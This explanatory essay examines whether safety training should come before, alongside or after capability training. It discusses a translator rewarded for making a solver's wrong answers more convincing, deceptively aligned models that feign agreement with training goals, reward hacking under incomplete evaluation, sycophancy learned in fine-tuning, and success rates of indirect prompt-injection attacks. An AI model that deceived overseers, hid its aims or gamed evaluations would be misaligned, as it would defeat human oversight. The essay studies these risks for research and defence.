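A solver that is trained for correctness and then frozen can't be trained further to produce answers that the translator can justify. Suppose a solution counts only if it is correct and the verifier accepts it. The solver can use a shortcut that gives the right answer 90% of the time, but the translator can justify only 60% of those right answers, for a final score of 54%. A slower method is right 80% of the time, and the translator can justify 95% of its right answers, for a score of 76%. Training for correctness selects the shortcut, so if these are the only two methods, the staging loss is 22 points.

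This loss is probably small in grade-school mathematics, where nearly every correct answer has a short justification. It could be much larger where good judgements are hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but struggle to explain.

The faithful translator must also argue for the solver's wrong answers, and Kim and Lee's solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Someone who writes out a proof may notice an error and correct the answer, but this translator loses reward if it does so. In the theoretical game, it even gets more reward for making a wrong answer more convincing.

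The reward in the experiments only partly removes this incentive. The program compares several translations of the same solution and rescales the verifier's scores so that their average is 0. A faithful translation with a below-average score receives −2. One with an above-average score receives that score if the solver was right, and the negative of it if the solver was wrong. Suppose four faithful translations of a wrong solution have scores of 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.2. Their rewards are −1.4, −0.4, −2 and −2, so training favours the second, which is slightly more convincing than average. If the translator could report that it found no justification, it would not have to defend the error, but the current rules would count such a report as unfaithful.

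Finally, faithfulness concerns only the answer. The solver could guess correctly, and the translator could then write a valid proof unrelated to how the solver reached the answer. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, but not if they want to know why the system chose it, for example to find out whether it was pursuing some other aim.

The split may have an advantage here too, because the solver's reasoning is not trained to pass a verifier's checks. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. A developer can keep the solver's original reasoning for inspection, although the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues showed that training for correctness alone can make such reasoning hard to read.

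*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) recommends making verification part of the solver's training, so that models learn to state intermediate claims that a program can check with little compute. Chip designers similarly add structures that make a finished chip easier to test. The paper's experiments used models without such training and checked their mathematical identities as they reasoned, which took about 22 to 25 milliseconds per check. A developer could also train a solver and translator separately, then train them together. The solver could then learn to favour answers it can justify, without learning mathematics from a 9.6% start while playing the game.

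## Adding safety training after capability or alongside it

A model trained for capability first may develop habits, knowledge or even goals that later safety training cannot fully remove. Training for safety from the start could avoid this but might produce a less capable model. Kokotajlo (2019), in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, presented these two problems as a dilemma for "prosaic" alignment, the attempt to make advanced AI safe using existing training methods.

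### The dilemma of 2019

The argument has five premises:

1. The most capable systems will come from the best algorithms and architectures, trained on the best objectives and data. A system that lacks any of these will be much less capable.
2. A safety scheme replaces the best objective or data with its own.
3. Training for capability alone produces a system with goals that differ from what people want.
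4. Later training cannot reliably change those goals.
5. A developer must either use the safety scheme from scratch or apply it to a finished system.

Kokotajlo's main example of a safety scheme is debate, which rewards an AI for winning arguments before human judges. An AI trained only on debates might never learn enough to argue well about complex topics. The alternative is to train a general agent first, for instance on a large collection of video games, and then retrain it to debate. But the retraining might produce a deceptively aligned system, which behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal.

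Training a system from scratch by debate leaves a search gap, because debates alone teach it too little. Retraining an already capable system risks a worse result than joint training would give, and that loss is hard to detect. A deceptive system can score as well in training as one that shares the developer's aims, so the loss may appear only in deployment, when the system has a chance to act differently.

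Kokotajlo distinguished two ways for a safe system to be uncompetitive. It could cost much more than an unsafe one, or it could arrive later, leaving a period in which people can build powerful systems but not safe ones. The second possibility worried him more. He added that an uncompetitive scheme could still be useful if campaigners stopped others from building or deploying the unsafe systems, though he expected that to be hard too.

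### Training for both at once

In the comments, Paul Christiano rejected the fifth premise. He usually imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update affecting both, so that the question-answerer always has the agent's knowledge. He also thought adding the question-answerer afterwards would work badly, whether or not the agent had hidden goals. Its answers could not use patterns learned from the main objective, so its understanding would fall short of the agent's, and developers could not rely on it to detect catastrophically bad behaviour.

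Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano replied that one could equally ask whether it would stay as good if fine-tuned to answer questions later. He divided the problem into two questions:

- Does a policy exist that plays StarCraft and answers questions, but is only slightly larger than one that just plays?
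- Can joint optimisation find that policy with only slightly more training?

The first question is about how much the constraint worsens the best achievable result, and the second is about the search gap. Christiano thought the answer to the first was reasonably likely to be yes, because the model would only have to report what it already knew. He thought the answer to the second was probably yes too.

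Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that joint training made the dilemma much less serious, but warned that its effect on competitiveness was hard to predict. Kokotajlo accepted that this was the crux and remained more sceptical. He doubted that adding tasks from an unrelated domain to a process like AlphaStar's would work. If fine-tuning had the same difficulty, all three options would be uncompetitive. Shah replied that the questions would not come from an unrelated domain, because explaining how to counter a strategy uses much the same knowledge as countering it. The extra task might therefore even help.

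Two later projects offer only indirect evidence on this, because neither trained a model to report what it knew. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into RL, and labellers liked the model no less. Limozin and colleagues examined joint runs that did worse than staged training in mathematics.

### Does pretraining give a model goals?

Another commenter, John Maxwell, disputed the third premise. He expected the most capable systems to come from unsupervised learning, such as predicting the next word, and saw no reason why this would produce an agent with goals. Kokotajlo suggested several ways it could. For example, a model might predict a text by simulating the person writing it, and the simulated person might realise what was happening and start to act strategically. But Kokotajlo amended the post to say that the dilemma would not really arise if prediction reliably produced systems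 that were not agents.

He later wrote that this had turned out to be true enough in practice, and that his doubt had been reasonable but too strong. He thought pretrained models were probably neither agents nor aware of their own situation, although he did not rule out dangerous levels of agency in the limit.

*Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (2021) argues that staging raises the risk of deception if pretraining does produce a model with goals. It considers three kinds of model:

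- A model whose own goal is the pretraining objective. Replacing that goal is about as hard as teaching a new one from scratch. But the model already understands what people approve of, so it can easily learn to seek approval as a means to its old goal.
- A model whose goal is to do whatever it believes its training rewards. Fine-tuning has to redirect this goal to a new objective, and a capable model may work out the new objective before the updates have redirected the goal.
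- A model that is already deceptive. It has probably predicted that fine-tuning will follow, so it will pretend to share the new objective as well.

The comparison assumes that staged training and direct training produce equally capable models. The post says this is probably false, because there is rarely enough data to train directly for the final task. It also acknowledges that pretraining could still make models safer overall. A commenter objected that language models do not pursue low prediction error as a goal, because when a model writes its own text, there is no true next word to predict and so the goal is undefined. The commenter thought the argument might apply better to a model trained with RL on one task and then on another.

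That exception matters for current pipelines. *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, describes RL on checkable answers and software engineering before RL on human preferences. If the 2019 worry applies to such models, the risk comes from doing capability RL before safety training, rather than pretraining before fine-tuning. The argument is still only conceptual, and the timing experiments measure behaviour, which cannot show whether a model has hidden goals.

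### Safety during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using automatic scores to discourage toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. The best of their five methods, conditional training, labels each piece of text as good or bad during pretraining. The developer then prompts the finished model for good text. Conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and preserved performance on other tasks.

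A model given ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuned on feedback did much less well than one trained on the same kind of feedback throughout, even when fine-tuning took up half the token budget. But the model trained on feedback throughout also received about twice as much of it, so the result does not isolate the effect of timing.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues filtered out some harmful text and rewrote some of it with explanations of why it was harmful. They also added examples of refusals and tagged the remaining harmful passages so that the model could steer away from similar text when generating. The full method reduced the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering its scores on general tasks.

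In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They used the same underlying text but introduced the safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Introducing them earlier generally made the model more robust without making it refuse harmless requests more often. The advantage was clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which often weakens safety training. Starting earlier also exposes the model to more of the treated text, so here too timing and quantity change together.

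The strongest evidence on deliberate tampering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt or search result, so the paper recommends combining filtering with other defences.

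In the three-answer example, a safety stage could not recover an answer that the first stage had eliminated. Filtering pretraining data uses the same effect to protect a model. The developer keeps knowledge out of the model so that an attacker who fine-tunes it later cannot recover that knowledge. A safeguard added after pretraining may only suppress the knowledge, leaving it in the parameters, where fine-tuning can bring it back.

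Pretraining can also influence a model's general dispositions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

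Not every result favours starting with clean data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the base model's output more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove. After an adjustment to their internal activations, the models trained on toxic text offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. They also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which lets a developer suppress it without affecting much else. A developer who chose the base model with the least toxic output would therefore have chosen the wrong one, as with designs A and B.

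The two findings are compatible because they concern different threats. If the developer controls the last stage, some exposure to harmful text may help that stage work. If someone else can fine-tune the model afterwards, it is harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned than to recover knowledge that a safety stage suppressed. The effects may also differ between facts about weapons and a style such as toxicity. All these models are small by current standards, and none of the experiments shows how the effects change in models hundreds of times larger.

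### Mixing a little safety data into capability training

Most developers cannot repeat pretraining, so they start with a model that is already reasonably safe and train it for a new skill. This can make the model less safe in ways they did not expect. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An obvious precaution is to include some safety examples in the new training data.

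Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested whether this is enough. They used only a small set of safety examples, less than a quarter the size of the task data, which did not cover all the situations in which problems might appear. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming to teach it that advice without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. This was a controlled version of the case in which a useful behaviour becomes dangerous outside its proper context. The safety data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

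Adding these safety examples to the training data made the model's behaviour on general questions slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A more varied set worked better.

Two other uses of limited safety data gave better trade-offs: DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and a KL penalty that kept the model's answers to the safety prompts close to those of the original model. Longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further but did not eliminate it. Another group had independently found the KL penalty more effective than mixing on the same medical data.

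With unlimited samples, training on answers from the original model would have much the same effect as the penalty, and one reader was surprised that it didn't here. If the original model starts an answer with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, enough samples would teach both proportions. But a single example contains only one of the words and pushes its probability towards 100%, whereas the penalty compares all the probabilities at once. The model can also memorise a few hundred examples without keeping the behaviour they illustrate. These differences may explain the result, although Azarbal and colleagues did not test this.

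The second experiment trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model always agreed. The model became better at arithmetic, including a related operation that the examples never mentioned. But it also started to confirm false answers to questions that it would have answered correctly if asked directly. It did this in other areas of mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medicine.

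The safety data here showed an assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. The best trade-off came from gradient projection. If $g$ is the gradient for the task and $a$ the gradient for the safety data, the program replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a$$

Removing the part of the task update that would change the loss on the safety data leaves that loss almost unchanged after a small step. The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. Only safety examples about greatest common divisors, not those from more distant subjects, prevented false agreement on that topic.

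A simpler experiment shows why coverage matters. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to choose a colour from the position of a point and an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours only for words expressing positive emotions. The model learned the change but also got every other category of word wrong. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category, such as food, corrected the answers for that word but did little for others. With five words from the same category, the improvement began to spread to other words. Answers for negative emotion words, which are close in meaning to the positive ones, were the hardest to restore.

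The training was joint, but the safety data were only a proxy for good behaviour in every situation. A model can satisfy this proxy by behaving well only on the few subjects the data cover. Azarbal and colleagues did not test a separate safety stage, so their experiments do not show whether one would have used the same examples better.

### Putting the protective stage last

A developer can also train for capability freely and add protection at the end. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) chose this order in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* to defend models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or tool result that the model reads. LLMON, a format developed at IBM, marks instructions and data with reserved tokens. The prompt states which instruction to carry out, and the model learns to treat everything else as material to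 read.

Shbita and colleagues trained Granite 4.1 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in three phases:

1. SFT on 4.4 million examples in the LLMON format. About 130,000 contained a hidden instruction, and the target answer ignored it.
2. Five stages of RL on about 169,000 prompts, covering reasoning, human preferences, knowledge calibration and mathematics. None had an objective concerning hidden instructions.
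3. DPO on about 1,000 pairs of the model's own responses to tool results that contained hidden instructions.

They put DPO last so that the RL stages could not weaken the protection. The DPO stage was very small, with one pass over 1,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 31 updates. It also used a low learning rate, which limits how much the stage can disturb other skills.

The table compares the finished models with ordinary versions trained in a standard chat format. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

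| Attack | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in text (OPI benchmark) | 100.0 | 0.1 | 96.3 | 0.02 |
| Hidden in tool results (ASB benchmark) | 99.2 | 5.6 | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| Hidden in input, IBM's own tests | 97.2 | 15.4 | 99.3 | 20.2 |
| Direct request from the user | 82.4 | 62.9 | 90.8 | 67.3 |
| Conversation of up to 20 turns | 85.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 63.0 |

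The protection against hidden instructions is strong, although IBM's varied attacks succeeded more often than the published ones. The format helps much less against harmful requests from the user, because it correctly marks them as instructions. Average capability did not change in the smaller model and fell by 1.4 points in the larger one, whose mathematics score dropped from 84.1 to 79.6.

These results provide little evidence about the order of the stages. Shbita and colleagues did not compare different orders, and the ordinary models lacked the LLMON format and its training data as well as the final DPO stage. Their reasoning is plausible because later stages often undo earlier ones, but this does not always happen. Olmo's safety scores, for example, rose during RL that did not target safety.

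The LLMON pipeline is also less purely "safety last" than the position of DPO suggests, since the model learned to ignore hidden instructions from the beginning of SFT and DPO reinforces that behaviour. If the model had never ignored a hidden instruction before DPO, it would have produced few good responses to use as preferred answers. Putting safety training last also doesn't protect it from later changes, because a customer who fine-tunes the model adds another stage, which may contain no safety data.

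### Stages that developers can inspect and replace

Separate stages have practical advantages that the final score does not capture. A developer who saves the model before and after each stage can test the copies to see which stage caused a change. For example, Ettinger and colleagues could tell that Olmo lost its chat gains during RL. If they had mixed the same data into one run, they would have needed more runs, each leaving out one part of the data, to find the cause.

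A separate stage is also easy to repeat. If someone discovers a new kind of prompt injection, IBM could collect new response pairs and rerun the last 31 or so updates. This advantage is greatest for the last stage, because replacing an earlier stage changes the starting point of every later one, which the developer must then rerun and retest.

An audit after one stage does not guarantee how the finished system will behave. A later stage may weaken the behaviour that the auditor approved, and two stages that are harmless separately may cause a problem together. Testing each stage can help developers find the source of a fault, but they still need to test the complete system.

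### Keeping a check out of training

Developers have a reason to leave one measure of what they want out of training, although perfect joint optimisation would use every available measure. Once training rewards a model for passing a check, a good score may mean that the model has the quality the check was meant to detect, or only that it has learned to pass. A check left out of training remains better evidence of that quality.

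Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a formal account of what goes wrong. In their model, an AI divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. If $w_i$ is the value of quality $i$ to the developer and $r_i$ the weight it has in the evaluation, the AI behaves as if the quality were worth

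$$\lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i \;\text{ if evaluated}, \qquad (1 - \lambda) w_i \;\text{ if not}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. They prove that the AI then puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation omits.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r_1 = w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the AI acts as if the first were worth 1 and the second 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on the first and 20% on the second, when an equal split would be best. The total value falls by about 5%, but the score on the first quality rises by 26%. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the system had improved. A separate check on the second quality would show a fall of 37%.

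The conclusion follows closely from the assumptions, since the formula already gives omitted qualities a lower weight. The model also assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve the others, but real qualities often improve together, as mathematics and search did at first in Wang and colleagues' experiments on four-stage training. The result is therefore better read as a description of how an incomplete objective can mislead than as proof that it always will.

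Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when an AI can use many tools, because a developer may care about how each pair of tools works together as well as about each tool. If half of all pairs interact, there are at least 115 qualities to evaluate with 20 tools and at least 2,575 with 100. A developer who runs two tests per tool covers at most 35% of these qualities with 20 tools and 8% with 100. These percentages assume that each test covers one quality, but a realistic task may use many tools at once.

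OpenAI applied this argument to the hidden reasoning of its o1 model, introduced in 2024. It said that it could not train that reasoning to comply with policies or please users if the reasoning was to remain useful for monitoring. It trained the final answers for safety and left the reasoning as a separate source of evidence. The drawback is that unconstrained reasoning may contain unsuitable material, which OpenAI gave as one reason for not showing it to users.

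A safety test can influence training even if it never supplies a reward. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a developer trains 20 such models independently and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can still use the test to find faults, but after many rounds of retraining, judging whether the final model is safe requires a different test that did not guide any of the retraining decisions.
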